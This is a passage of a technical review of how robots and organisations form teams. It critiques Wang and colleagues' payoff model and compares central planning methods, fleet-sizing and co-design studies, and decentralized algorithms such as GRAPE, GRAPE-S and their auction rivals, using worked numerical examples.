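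### The simulations

Wang and colleagues then simulated 15 organisations, five of each type, at random places on a square field. Each had a random amount of resource between 1 and a cap. They ran 1,000 games for each combination of seven field widths and six caps, both ranging from 1 to 100, for a total of 42,000 games.

Every organisation started alone. At each step, the program picked one at random and let it join a group that would accept it, or go back to being alone, if that raised its payoff. Every run ended in fewer than 200 steps, when no organisation could raise its payoff this way.

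They found that:

- a higher cap on resources led to larger and therefore fewer groups;
- a wider field led to smaller groups;
- larger groups contained more types;
- on the smallest field, the size and diversity of groups hardly depended on the cap.

No partnerships formed when every organisation had a resource of 1 and the field was wide, but partnerships always formed under the highest resource cap, even on wide fields. Wang and colleagues conclude that organisations with few resources join only with close neighbours, while abundant resources hold groups together over long distances. They attribute the larger groups under higher caps to dependence, since a higher cap gives some organisations a lot and leaves others with little.

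### What made the groups larger

The experiment can't separate the effect of dependence from the effect of wealth. Every organisation has 1 unit when the cap is 1, but when the cap is 100 the average is about 50 units and the standard deviation about 29. Raising the cap therefore makes the organisations both richer and less equal, and either change could explain the larger groups.

The formula supports wealth as the explanation. The table gives the greatest distance, calculated using R/e^D, at which two agents of different types both gain by pairing up.

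| Resources of the two agents | Limit for the richer | Limit for the poorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50 and 50 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| 90 and 10 | 2.41 | 4.61 |
| 99 and 1 | 0.70 | 5.29 |

Raising each agent's resource from 1 to 50 more than triples the distance at which both agree to form a coalition, even though their resources stay equal. Splitting a fixed total of 100 less equally shortens that distance. The poorer agent becomes more willing, but the richer one has less to gain and can refuse. The same happens if the payoff is R divided by any other penalty for distance, because the penalty doesn't affect how much each agent's resource grows.

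Inequality across the whole population could still help, since it produces some pairs in which both agents are rich. Testing this would require comparing populations with almost the same average resources but different spreads, such as resources drawn from 40 to 60 and from 1 to 100.

A higher cap also makes diversity worth more relative to quantity, because doubling all resources doubles the plain total but quadruples the bonus. Three agents of different types with 1 unit each have a total of 3 and a bonus of 3. With 100 units each, they have a total of 300 and a bonus of 30,000, so the bonus makes up 99% of the group's resource. In the highest-cap simulations, a diverse group's resource therefore comes almost entirely from the bonus, while in the lowest-cap ones the bonus and the plain total contribute similar amounts.

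For the same reason, the results depend on the units. Suppose two rescue agencies of different types each have 2,000 litres of supplies. If supplies are measured in thousands of litres, each agency has 2 units and the two will team up within a distance of 1.39. If supplies are measured in litres, each has 2,000 units and the two will team up within 7.60. The unit of distance is also unspecified, so 1.39 could mean metres or kilometres. Two constants, one to scale the bonus and one to scale the distance, would remove the ambiguity, but someone would have to estimate them from real groups.

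The finding that larger groups contain more types is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same would be true of groups formed at random. If groups were drawn at random from five agents of each of three types, a pair would contain 1.71 types on average, a group of three 2.21, and a group of four 2.54. The simulated groups would show that the bonus matters only if they were more diverse than random groups of the same size. Wang and colleagues don't make that comparison. They also always use five organisations of each type, so they don't test the effect of changing the mix of types in the population.

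### Which payoff the simulations used

Wang and colleagues give R/e^D only as an example of a suitable payoff, and they don't say which function they simulated. Their results suggest it was a different function.

Since everyone starts alone, the first group has to be a pair. With R/e^D, two agents of different types with 100 units of resources each gain by pairing only if they are within 4.6 of each other. A third agent with 100 units can then join only if its distances to the two members add up to less than 1.09. The field in the widest setting is 100 across. According to MathWorld's *Square Line Picking*, two random points in a square that size are on average 52 apart, and the distribution it gives implies that only about 0.6% of random pairs are within 4.6.

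The 15 organisations form 75 pairs whose members differ in type. Even if every organisation had the maximum of 100, only about 0.5 of these pairs would be close enough on average, so more than half of the runs would produce no partnership. But Wang and colleagues report that partnerships always formed at the highest cap, even on wide fields.

Their small worked example has the same problem. One of its nine organisations has a resource of 1 and is at least 1 away from all the others. Its three nearest neighbours have resources of 5, 2 and 20. With R/e^D, they would accept it only if it were within 0.79, 0.92 and 0.72 of them, respectively. A larger group would lose even more by taking it in, so it would stay alone. In the reported outcome, however, the nine organisations form one group of three and three pairs, with none left alone. Their formula for D can also be read as counting each distance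 twice, but that would only make groups harder to form.

A gentler penalty fits these reports better. If the payoff is R/(1 + D), which is like the function in the 2021 example, two agents with 100 units each would gain by pairing up as far as 101 apart, which covers most of the field. The organisation with 1 unit could pair with its neighbour that has 2, since both would get 2.5. Two agents with 1 unit each would have to be within 2 of each other to gain, so hardly any would pair up on a wide field, as reported. Wang and colleagues may not have used this function, but it could produce what they describe.

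The three-agent example shows the same pattern with R/(1 + D). The trio does better than the pair up to a distance of 1.67, the third agent wants to join up to 2.67, and pairs do better than single agents up to 3. Between 1.67 and 2.67, the pair still refuses a willing third agent. At a distance of 2, for example, each agent gets 2.67 in the pair and would get 2.57 in the trio. But the limit for two well-resourced agents rises from 4.6 to 101. Anyone using the model to decide how far apart the members of a real team can be has to choose the function first, and the simulations don't help with that choice.

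### What the model leaves out

In the model, each agent has only its own type of resource. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a company may also have public legitimacy and a government agency may have money. The assumption is harder to accept for robots, because many ground vehicles, like drones, carry cameras.

The formula can handle agents with more than one type of resource, but they behave differently from specialists. A specialist with 2 units of one type gets 2 alone, while an all-rounder with 1 unit of each of two types gets 3. Two all-rounders together have (2, 2, 0), which is worth 8, the same as two specialists of different types. The all-rounders therefore gain less from teaming up, and do so only within a distance of 0.98, compared with 1.39 for the specialists. A model that allows each robot only one type of resource therefore overstates the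 maximum distance at which versatile robots would team up.

The bonus also treats any two types as useful to each other and no type as essential. A drone and a medic with 2 units each score 8 without any vehicle, the same as any other two types with those amounts. Many robot tasks don't fit these assumptions. In the firefighting model of Karam and colleagues, a team without water robots can't put out any fire, however good its sensing. The sum of products suits partnerships where every added type helps, but it would mislead a planner whose task requires a particular machine.

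In this model, proximity only helps. If all 15 organisations were in the same place, D would be zero, every newcomer would add to R, and they would form a single group. But robots in the same place get in each other's way, which was the main reason adding robots lowered the total in the puck-collecting experiments. Wang and colleagues mention other drawbacks of large groups in their introduction, including slow decisions and members who don't do their share, but the formula includes none of them except through distance.

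Finally, groups in this model don't affect one another, as in most work on robot teams. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026), which studies groups that train machine-learning models together, notes that competition or shared capacity limits call for a partition-function game, in which each group's payoff depends on how everyone else is divided. For example, two relief partnerships that apply for the same grant affect each other's chances of getting it.

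The 2021 model included one kind of competition, in which stronger groups lower the payoffs of weaker ones. The proof still works, because a change that affects only weaker groups can't lower any entry further up the list. The 2025 model drops this competition term. Even with the term, the proof wouldn't cover a small team that blocks a road a stronger team needs, because there a weaker group harms a stronger one.

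## Choosing teams centrally

When one organisation owns all the robots, a single program, usually called a planner, can choose every team without needing any robot's agreement. The number of possible assignments makes this difficult, and planning methods differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of them.

### Counting types instead of robots

A set of ten drones and ten ground vehicles has 1,048,576 subsets, including the empty one. If the drones are interchangeable and so are the vehicles, these subsets have 121 distinct compositions, because each can include 0 to 10 drones and 0 to 10 vehicles.

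From the values of these compositions, a planner can find the best partition by dynamic programming, a technique that solves small cases first and reuses their answers in larger ones. Let V(s, t) be the value of a team of s drones and t vehicles, and let f(a, b) be the highest total that a drones and b vehicles can earn. With no robots, f is 0. Otherwise:

f(a, b) = the largest value of V(s, t) + f(a − s, b − t), over every non-empty team with s ≤ a and t ≤ b

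The planner tries every possible team and adds the best total for the robots left over, which it has already worked out.

In the earlier case of four drones and two carriers, ignoring travel, a carrier earns 100 with one drone and 120 with two or more, and adding a second carrier to the same team earns nothing extra. One team of all six machines therefore earns 120. If one drone and one carrier form a team, the remaining three drones and carrier can earn at most 120, for a total of 220. If two drones and one carrier form a team, the remaining machines can form an identical team, for a total of 240, the highest possible.

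*Complexity of coalition structure generation* (2011) proves that this approach takes polynomial time for any fixed number of types. However, the work grows faster when there are more types. The table shows the number of compositions for 20 robots and the number of sums the planner must compare.

| How the 20 robots divide into types | Compositions | Sums to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 types of 10 | 121 | 4,235 |
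| 4 types of 5 | 1,296 | 193,185 |
| 10 types of 2 | 59,049 | 60,407,127 |
| 20 types of 1 | 1,048,576 | 3,485,735,825 |

The method also works for robots that can't lend each other equipment, because it uses only the value of each composition. If the tasks differ, the planner can add them one at a time and record the best total value for each combination of drone and vehicle counts used so far.

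Types help less when the robots start from different places, as in the earthquake example. Ten drones and ten vehicles divided between two depots make four types, so the problem is still easy. But if all 20 robots are scattered around a town, each one is its own type.

### When every robot is different

The last row of the table is the general form of dynamic programming, which treats every agent separately. Its running time grows in proportion to 3^n for n agents, according to *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014), while checking every partition can take time proportional to n^n. Dynamic programming also needs a lot of memory and gives no answer until it finishes.

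Another exact approach, called branch and bound, rules out whole groups of partitions at once. Four robots can divide into teams of sizes 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 or 1+1+1+1. Suppose the best single robot is worth 10, the best pair 30, the best trio 35 and all four together 50. Then a partition into two pairs can be worth at most 60, and any other combination of sizes at most 50. If the planner checks the pairs first and finds a partition worth 52, it can skip every other combination of sizes. It can also stop early and use the best partition found so far.

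*Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) describes the fastest existing exact algorithms, ODP-IP and BOSS, as combining dynamic programming with branch and bound. The paper's own program works out beforehand which team sizes it needs to split. With four robots, for example, splitting the full group and the pairs is enough to reach every partition, so it never has to split a trio. The program was faster than the existing algorithms for several ways of generating team values. When there are too many agents for any exact method, Taguelmimt and colleagues consider heuristics, which are fast but don't guarantee the best answer, the only practical option.

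With m tasks, it is NP-hard in general even to guarantee a total within a factor of m^(1−ε) of the best, for any ε above zero. A planner can get within a factor of m by assigning robots only to the most valuable task they can manage, so there is little room for improvement in the worst case.

Limiting team size allows a better guarantee. Suppose no team can have more than k robots, and the planner repeatedly picks the most valuable pairing of a team with a task, then sets those robots and that task aside. Each choice can block at most k + 1 pairings in the best plan, one for each robot and one for the task, and none of these is worth more than the choice itself. The planner therefore gets at least 1/(k + 1) of the best total, or a quarter with teams of up to three. This guarantee is weak, but heuristics often perform far better than their proven bounds.

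### Solving small groups exactly

Martin and colleagues developed iterative clustering, a heuristic that solves many small problems exactly instead of one large one. All robots start unassigned, and each round has four steps.

1. The planner groups each task with the robots now assigned to it. Each idle robot, and each task without robots, starts as its own group.
2. It picks a group at random and merges it with another, provided that the result has no more than six robots and three tasks. It continues until no more groups can merge.
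3. Within each group, it finds the best assignment of the robots to the tasks by branch and bound, leaving robots idle if that pays better.
4. It puts these assignments together, dissolves the groups and starts again.

The planner can choose groups to merge either at random or with guidance. The guided version merges two groups only if a robot in one could be useful for a task in the other, and it favours groups that are close together.

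Solving small groups separately greatly reduces the number of assignments to consider. If each of 50 robots can go to any of 25 tasks or stay idle, there are more than 10^70 possible assignments. A group of six robots and three tasks has at most 4^6 = 4,096. The number of groups grows in proportion to the number of robots and tasks, and so does the time spent solving them in each round.

The total value never falls from one round to the next. Robots always stay in the same group as their current task, so every group can keep its current teams, and the planner changes a group's assignment only for one that is at least as good. If the planner split a team between two groups, neither group could keep the team together, and the total could fall.

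But the total can get stuck below the best possible value. Suppose three robots can do either three small jobs, which are worth 20 each and need one robot each, or one large job, which is worth 100 and needs all three robots. If the planner first groups the robots with the small jobs, each robot takes one, for a total of 60. To switch to the large job, the planner would need all four jobs in one group, but a group can have at most three. The total stays at 60 however long the planner runs, though it would have reached 100 if the large job had been in the robots' group at the start.

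Martin and colleagues prove a limit on how bad these traps can be. If teams have at most L robots, and groups have at most L_r robots and L_t tasks, an assignment can trap the random version only if every improvement requires moving more than this many robots at once:

min(L_r / L − 1, L_t − 1)

In the experiments, teams had at most three robots, so with groups of six robots and three tasks the limit is min(1, 2) = 1. The guarantee therefore covers only improvements that need a single robot to move. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every team involved is full, so the method can often make larger changes. To guarantee finding every two-move improvement, the planner would need groups of nine robots. Each group would have up to 262,144 possible assignments, 64 times as many as a group of six.

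The guided version has no such guarantee, because it never forms some groups that might be needed. An occasional random merge would restore the guarantee. Martin and colleagues also suggest restarting the method or randomly changing the assignment to escape traps, but they haven't tested either.

### How iterative clustering compares with other methods

Martin and colleagues tested the method in simulation, placing robots of three types and tasks of ten types at random in a square. Some tasks gave increasing returns to extra robots, while others gave constant or diminishing returns. On 500 problems with 10 robots and 5 tasks, small enough to solve exactly, both versions averaged 99.9% of the best possible total. The random version found the best assignment in 99.6% of cases and the guided version in 99.0%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

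They then compared it with three other methods on 50 robots and 25 tasks:

- Simulated annealing replaces one team at random and keeps the change if it helps. It sometimes accepts a worse result too, but less often as time passes.
- In the group auction, each task bids for teams according to their average reward per robot.
- In the hedonic method, each robot in turn joins the team where it adds the most.

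The table gives each method's average total over 100 tests, as a percentage of the best total that any method found.

| Method | After 0.1 seconds | After 0.5 seconds | After 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, guided | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 |
| Clustering, random | 87.4 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Simulated annealing | 82.7 | 91.4 | 97.8 |
| Group auction | 0 | 0 | 96.0 |
| Hedonic method | 71.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 |

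The auction produces nothing at first because it has to evaluate every feasible team before bidding starts, and 50 robots can form 20,875 teams of up to three. The hedonic method finishes almost immediately, but it shares the weakness described earlier for methods that place robots one at a time.

Clustering has the clearest advantage when time is short. After two seconds, annealing is less than two percentage points behind. The auction's score had a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that all 100 tests used the same problem. If so, the gaps between the methods could be quite different on other problems.

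Limiting group size involves a trade-off. In tests with 100 robots and 50 tasks, larger groups were less likely to get stuck at a low total, but smaller groups settled sooner because each round was quick.

The largest problem had 1,000 robots and 500 tasks. The random version still ran efficiently, but the guided version's first round took about 3 seconds because it had to calculate merging probabilities for so many groups. Nobody can compute the best total at that size, so we can't tell from the 99.9% result on small problems how close the method came to it.

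### How many robots of each type to own

All of these methods take the fleet as given. Someone must first decide how many robots of each type to buy, without knowing exactly what they will have to do.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (Garces, Castro and colleagues, 2026) studies how to assign tasks to robots on hospital wards. It uses real nursing requests from June 2024 to June 2025 on four floors of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, each with about 25 to 30 beds. In the simulation, monitoring robots take patients' vital signs, and delivery robots bring medication from a supply room to the patient. Neither type can do the other's job.

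They first sized the two types of robot separately. For each past day on each floor, the program simulated a small fleet and added a robot whenever a request failed or missed its deadline, until the fleet could handle the whole day. They then took the 99th percentile for each type, the smallest number that would have been enough on at least 99% of days, which gave six monitoring robots and two delivery robots.

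Next, they simulated all the past days with the combined fleet. The fleet handled too few of those days, so the program added a robot of the type that could have served the most failed requests. The final fleet had six monitoring robots and three delivery robots.

Garces and colleagues explain that the separate percentiles don't account for how the requests, routes and deadlines of the two types interact. For example, a robot may have to wait while another works in the same room. The failure rates of the types can also add up. If 1% of days need more than six monitoring robots and a different 1% need more than two delivery robots, a fleet of six monitoring and two delivery robots fails on 2% of days. With five types, up to 5% of days could fail.

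The procedure picks the next robot by the number of failures alone, so it would add an expensive robot before a cheap one if the expensive type had slightly more failures. It also didn't test a fleet of seven monitoring robots and two delivery robots, which might have met the target too. Garces and colleagues note that success on past days doesn't prove that the fleet can meet future demand.

Each request in the hospital needs only one robot, so the robots share a workload but don't form teams for individual tasks. If some requests needed one robot of each type, choosing the number of each type separately would be less reliable, because a robot might have to wait for its partner. The joint simulation would still show whether the fleet could handle the requests.

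### When a mixed fleet is worth having

The hospital needs two types of robot because it has two types of work, but a mixed fleet can also make sense when every robot does the same work. Stralz, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) studied this using co-design in *Task-Driven Co-Design of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*. Co-design means choosing the robots' hardware, the number of each type and the planning software together.

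The task was to search at least 95% of a 400 by 800 metre area. A fleet could have up to three medium drones, three large drones and three ground robots, with a choice of motors, batteries and three planning programs. Even with battery sizes limited to steps of 2 watt-hours, there are about 2.66 trillion possible designs. Before combining components, the method discards any that another matches or beats in every respect, so it doesn't have to check every design. Simulating the fleets took about 16 hours on a laptop, and finding the best designs took another half hour.

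The result is a set of designs in which cost, energy or time can't be improved without making another of the three worse. The cheapest was a single medium drone, which cost $668 and took over 33 minutes. The fastest used eight robots of all three types, cost $18,535 and took 160 seconds. Three large drones took 10 seconds longer and cost $5,906 less.

Stralz and colleagues found that tight time limits favour mixed fleets, while relaxed ones generally favour uniform fleets that use less energy. They also compared the best designs with all-ground fleets of up to nine robots.

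Ground-only fleets always did worse on cost and time than fleets with drones. For example, five ground robots took 270 seconds and cost $9,512, while one medium and two large drones took 240 seconds and cost $9,029. But ground-only fleets used no more energy than fleets with drones wherever both could finish in time. Nine ground robots took 170 seconds and used 139 watt-hours, while a mixed fleet finished in 160 seconds but used 356 watt-hours.

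The robots' specifications explain most of this. The faster large drone can sweep 1,600 square metres a second at top speed and costs about $4,200 without its battery, while the faster ground robot can sweep 420 square metres a second at top speed and costs about $1,900. The drone searches about 1.7 times as much area per dollar, but its motors and sensors use roughly three times as much energy per square metre.

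The fleet limits also affect the comparison. There could be only three robots of each type, so any fleet of more than three had to be mixed, and it is unsurprising that the fastest fleets were. A fourth large drone might have been a better addition than several smaller machines. The ground-only fleets did best on energy partly because they could have nine ground robots, while the mixed fleets could have only three. Some of the designs that beat the ground-only fleets on cost and time used only drones, so the experiment doesn't show that mixed fleets beat every uniform one.

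The best mix also depends on the task. When the goal was to find at least three of five hidden targets instead of covering an area, the best team for a budget of about $8,400 was two large drones, with no medium one.

Making these choices together also gives better results than making them one at a time. If a designer with $8,000 picks the planning program first, because its routes have few turns and seem to suit fast drones, the fastest fleet costs $7,928, takes 310 seconds and uses 295 watt-hours. Choosing everything together leads to a different program and two large drones, which cost $7,420, take 290 seconds and use 209 watt-hours. Fixing the robots' hardware first was even worse overall than fixing the planning program first.

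All of these results come from simulation. The program plans the routes before the robots set out, and the model doesn't include communication between robots or changes of plan along the way.

### Known and fixed benefits

Like Martin and colleagues, nearly all designers of central planning methods assume that the planner knows what each team will achieve and that this won't change. Dynamic programming needs a value for every composition, and the co-design study needs an accurate model of each robot's speed, sensing and energy use.

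Garces and colleagues drop the assumption that requests are known in advance. Before assigning a robot, their planner simulates 20 possible versions of the next hour, and it can keep a robot waiting in case something more urgent comes up. If recent predictions have been wrong, it gives new ones less weight. But it still relies on knowing which robots can do each job and how long the job takes.

A fast method helps when circumstances change, because the planner can rerun it. Iterative clustering could start from the current teams, since the proof that the total never falls holds for any starting assignment. But a faster method doesn't correct errors in the estimated benefits. After two seconds, clustering and simulated annealing differed by less than 2% of the total, and a designer's estimate of what a second drone adds to a rescue could easily be off by more than that.

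## Teams that robots form by themselves

A central planner has to collect information from every robot and send each one an assignment. Diehl and Adams (2023) point out in *GRAPE-S* that this is difficult in a disaster, where responders often have to bring their own radio network. Such networks have short range and little capacity, so a message to a distant planner passes through many radios, any of which can delay or lose it. Robots can avoid this problem by communicating only with their neighbours and choosing their own teams.

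Much of the recent work on large groups builds on GRAPE (Group Agent Partitioning and Placing Event), an algorithm by Jang and colleagues. GRAPE is based on Nash stability, meaning that no robot gains by switching teams on its own.

### How GRAPE works

Each robot knows the reward it would get at every task with any number of co-workers. It also keeps a list of each robot's current task, a count of how many times that list has changed, and a random number it drew when it last changed the list. All robots start idle, and each then repeats three steps.

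1. It works out its payoff at every task, assuming that all the others stay where the list puts them. If some task pays more than its present one, it switches, updates the list, adds one to the count and draws a new random number.
2. It sends the list, the count and the random number to its neighbours.
3. If a neighbour's list has a higher count, the robot adopts that list, including the place the list gives the robot itself. If the counts are equal, the list with the higher random number wins. A robot that has adopted a new list goes back to step 1, and the others keep sending theirs.

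Suppose four robots can all communicate with each other, task A is worth 12, and task B is worth 6. The robots at a task share its value equally, and travel does not reduce their shares.

| Robots at the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets at A | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Each gets at B | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

In the first round all four robots choose A, because each expects to be alone there. Their lists all have a count of one, so the list with the highest random number wins. The other three robots adopt it, which cancels their own moves and makes them idle again.

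In the second round, an idle robot can get 6 by either joining A or going to B. Suppose the winning list puts it at A. In the third round, the next robot can still get 6 at B but only 4 at A, so it goes to B. The last robot can get 4 at A or 3 at B, so it chooses A.

Three robots are now at A and one is at B. A robot that moved from A to B would get 3 instead of 4, and one that moved from B to A would get 3 instead of 6, so no robot moves. The robots do both tasks, so the total is 18, the highest possible. If the second robot chooses B instead, the other two both go to A and the result is the same.

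All the robots compute at the same time, but they keep only one change per round, so the teams develop as if the robots took turns. If the robots can receive messages only from their neighbours, several versions of the list may spread at once until one replaces the rest. This takes longer, but it works as long as a chain of radio links connects every robot to every other.

### Why the moves end

GRAPE is guaranteed to reach a Nash stable result if no robot ever prefers more co-workers to fewer at the same task, a condition Jang and colleagues call social inhibition. Robots can still prefer different tasks, for example because each favors the one nearer to it. The condition is plausible where robots get in each other's way, but it fails for the stick-pulling robots described earlier.

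To see why the condition is enough, suppose a group has already settled and one more robot arrives. It goes to the task it likes best, which then has one extra robot. The robots at other tasks still have no reason to move, because none of their options has improved. One of the newcomer's teammates may now want to leave. If it does, its old team returns to its earlier size, and the task it joins has the extra robot instead.

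The robot that left will not move again, because it chose its new task when that task had an extra member, and no later move makes any other task more attractive than it was then. The extra place therefore passes from task to task, and each robot moves at most once, so *n* robots, including the newcomer, make at most *n* moves.

If robots join one at a time, starting from none, the total number of moves is at most 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, where *n* is the number of robots. That is at most 10 moves for four robots and 51,360 for 320. Jang and colleagues simulated 320 robots and five tasks in three layouts, and the robots settled after 1,295 to 1,380 moves.

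### How far the total can fall short

Jang and colleagues also prove that the total payoff is at least half the best possible if, in addition, a team's combined payoff never falls when a robot joins.

The proof uses a second copy of every robot. The originals stay in their stable teams, and the copies join the teams that the best plan would give them. Extra members never lower a team's total, so this doubled workforce earns at least as much as the best plan. It also earns at most twice the stable total. The originals earn no more than before, because their teams have only grown. Each copy earns no more than its original would have earned if it alone had moved to that team, which is no more than the original already earns, because the teams are stable.

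The result can come close to this limit. Suppose A is worth 12 and there are three other tasks worth 2.9 each. All four robots end up at A, where each gets 3, for a total of 12. One robot at each task would earn 20.7. With ten robots, a main task worth 30 and nine other tasks worth 2.9 each, the robots get 53% of the best total.

Travel can break the condition behind the guarantee. If A is worth 12 however many robots come, and each robot's fuel is subtracted, every extra robot lowers the team's total. The guarantee also doesn't cover some of Jang and colleagues' simulations, in which a task's reward falls once a team passes a desired size. For such cases, they give a formula that uses the teams formed to calculate the minimum share of the best total they achieve. In problems with 80 to 320 robots, this minimum averaged at least 60–70%. In 100 problems with 12 robots and three tasks, small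 enough to find the best total by checking every possible assignment, the robots came close to it nearly every time.

### The one-at-a-time trap

Now suppose that the reward at B is 20, but only if at least two robots go there. The first robot goes to A for 12, the second joins it for a share of 6, the third for 4 and the fourth for 3. A robot that went to B alone would get nothing, so all four stay at A, for a total reward of 12. If two of them moved to B together, they would get 10 each, and the total for all four robots would be 32.

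The robots get 37.5% of the best total, less than half. The guarantee doesn't apply, because a robot's payoff at B rises from 0 to 10 when a second robot joins it. A better stable arrangement has one robot at A getting 12 and three at B getting 6.67 each. Two robots at each task isn't stable, because a robot at A could raise its payoff from 6 to 6.67 by moving to B. But robots that start idle and move one at a time never reach either arrangement.

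*Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* reports that agents changing teams one at a time can also stop before reaching the highest total payoff when each agent's payoff is the sum of its values with its teammates and both agents in a pair get the same value.

Jang and colleagues handle minimum team sizes with an artificial reward. Until a task has its minimum number of robots, joining it gives a robot a higher reward than joining any task that already has its minimum. In the example, a robot would get 13 at B if there were at most two robots there, including itself. The first two robots go to B. The third goes to A, where it gets 12. The fourth can get 6 at A or 6.67 as the third robot at B, so it chooses B, and the total reward is 32.

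This works only if there are enough robots to meet every task's minimum. Suppose four robots face three tasks that need two robots each. They can settle with two robots at one task and one at each of the others, and complete one task when they could have completed two. Neither lone robot gains by joining the other, because the pretend reward is the same at both tasks.

Robots also fill every minimum first, however little the task is worth. Jang and colleagues give the example of 100 robots and three tasks, one of which needs five robots but has a far smaller reward than the other two. The pretend payoff ensures that this task gets its five robots, whether or not this is a good use of them. A minimum is also only a number of robots, so it can't specify that a task needs one drone and one vehicle.

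### Robots with several skills

Diehl and Adams extended GRAPE to tasks that need different skills, which they call services. A robot may be able to search, lift and dig, but it performs only one service at a time. Each task needs a certain number of robots for each service, and the mission earns the task's value only if the team covers all of them. In their algorithm, GRAPE-S, a robot that joins a task to perform a service gets

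reward = e^(1 − x/k)

Here k is the number of robots the task needs for that service, and x is the number performing it, including the newcomer. If a task needs four lifters and has one, the next lifter gets e^(1/2), about 1.65. The lifter that fills the last place gets 1, and any further lifter gets less than 1. Robots therefore prefer filling an empty place to joining a service that already has enough robots, as they do with the pretend payoff.

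The reward doesn't depend on how much the task is worth. Diehl and Adams consider this reasonable when there are enough robots for every task. Every mission in their experiments needed exactly as many robots as were available, so the results don't show what happens when robots are scarce and have to choose between tasks.

The trap takes a different form when some robots are more versatile than others. Suppose one task needs a searcher and another needs a lifter. One robot can do either task, and the other can only search. If the versatile robot takes the search, the other has nothing to do. The versatile robot has no reason to switch, because its reward is 1 for either task.

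Diehl and Adams's second algorithm, Pair-GRAPE-S, adds a swap. An idle robot looks for another whose place it could take and that could fill a gap elsewhere, and both move at the same time. On 200 problems with ten services and five per robot, Pair-GRAPE-S used swaps in 111 and earned the full value in all 200. GRAPE-S alone earned the full value in most of them, but only 89.7% in one.

Swaps between two robots still miss some improvements. Suppose an idle robot can only search, a second robot is searching but could dig, a third is digging but could lift, and the unfilled place is for a lifter. Filling it requires all three to change jobs at once, which a swap between two robots cannot do.

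### Auctions

Auctions are the main alternative to robots choosing for themselves. In RACHNA, the market introduced earlier, tasks bid for bundles of services. A task wins a bundle if its bid covers what the robots already earn plus a small increase, and no task bids more than its own value. In the simultaneous descending auction, prices start above the value of any task and fall step by step until the tasks' values cover the prices of the robots they need.

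Diehl and Adams compared both auctions with GRAPE-S, using a version of RACHNA that can form large teams. They first ran all three on a single computer, with messages that arrived instantly. The auctions found the best or nearly the best teams but could be slow. When 1,000 robots could each perform all five services in the mission, GRAPE-S took less than 5 minutes and the descending auction took 20 to 30. RACHNA took over two hours when there were 500 tasks.

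A later experiment gave each simulated robot its own processor core, so that messages took time and could go missing. It left out RACHNA, which was too slow. GRAPE-S finished all 500 test missions in under 5 minutes, earning the full value in 495 and at least 96.7% in the rest. In missions with 500 robots and 250 tasks, the descending auction never finished within the one-hour limit and typically earned less than 5% of the value.

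Some of the auctions that finished also went badly, including one that earned only 63% of the value with 100 robots and 10 tasks. Diehl and Adams think lost or late messages were partly to blame, because they can block a bid or assign the same robot to two tasks. An auction depends on every robot knowing the current prices, whereas a GRAPE message contains the whole list, so a robot that misses one can catch up from the next.

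Sending whole lists uses a lot of data, though. The descending auction used less than 500 megabytes in each of these missions, while GRAPE-S used as much as 120 gigabytes for 500 robots, far more than a temporary radio network can be expected to carry. On the single computer, it had mostly needed about 750 megabytes for 500 robots. The total rose because robots often made choices from out-of-date lists, and the group then had to discard those choices.

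### Leaders for ten thousand robots

Robots of the same type are interchangeable, so they don't all need to take part in the decision. LeaderGRAPE-S adds one leader robot for each capability, and the robots with that capability run GRAPE-S among themselves under their leader. *Extremely Large Collective Coalition Formation* (Pusalkar and Adams, 2026) goes further with LN-GRAPE-S, an algorithm in which only the leaders negotiate.

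In LN-GRAPE-S, robots with identical capabilities pick a leader at random from among themselves. For each task, the leader works out how many followers it could usefully send, which is the largest gap its robots can fill there or, if fewer, all the robots it has left. It sends that many together to the task where they add most to a score, then broadcasts the result to the other leaders. As in GRAPE, the leaders decide which version of the plan to keep by the number of changes and a random number.

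For each capability a task needs, the score is

score = c × e^(1 − c/s)

where s is the number of units needed and c is the number assigned. It rises until the need is met and falls after that. If a leader has 12 lifters, and one task needs ten and another needs four, it can add 10 to the score at the first task or 4 at the second. It sends ten to the first and the last two to the second.

A leader's gain always equals the rise in the total score, as with the marginal-contribution payments described earlier, so the leaders stop at a Nash stable result. But the score gives partial credit for a half-staffed task, which adds nothing to the mission, and it doesn't account for how valuable each task is.

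Pusalkar and Adams tested missions with ten capabilities, using 25 random problems for each setting. All the missions had enough robots for every task. The table shows the average time and the total message size for 10,000 robots with two capabilities each.

| Tasks | GRAPE-S | LeaderGRAPE-S | LN-GRAPE-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 hours, 3,341 MB | 57 minutes, 960 MB | 49 seconds, 0.6 MB |
| 1,000 | 43 hours, 4,888 MB | 5.9 hours, 960 MB | 1.9 hours, 3.7 MB |
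| 5,000 | 107 hours, 5,706 MB | 8.7 hours, 960 MB | 24.5 hours, 6.5 MB |

LN-GRAPE-S used by far the fewest messages in every setting, and it was fastest when there were few tasks. With 5,000 tasks, it was nearly three times slower than LeaderGRAPE-S, because each task got only about two robots on average. Leaders had to send followers out one or two at a time and lost the advantage of large batches. With one capability per robot, the same mission took LN-GRAPE-S 4.3 hours and LeaderGRAPE-S 2.2 hours.

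LN-GRAPE-S achieved the full mission value in every setting except the one with 1,000 two-capability robots and ten tasks, where it averaged 89.5% of that value and got 63% in its worst run. LeaderGRAPE-S achieved the full value in all its trials.

The batch rule helps to explain the loss. If a task needs five lifters and two searchers, the leader of the robots that can do both sends five. Three of them then have a search capability that this task doesn't need and another task may lack. With only ten tasks, there are few where both capabilities are useful.

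Pusalkar and Adams note that even the worst run was above GRAPE's 50% guarantee. But that guarantee doesn't cover their missions, because a task with an incomplete team earns nothing.

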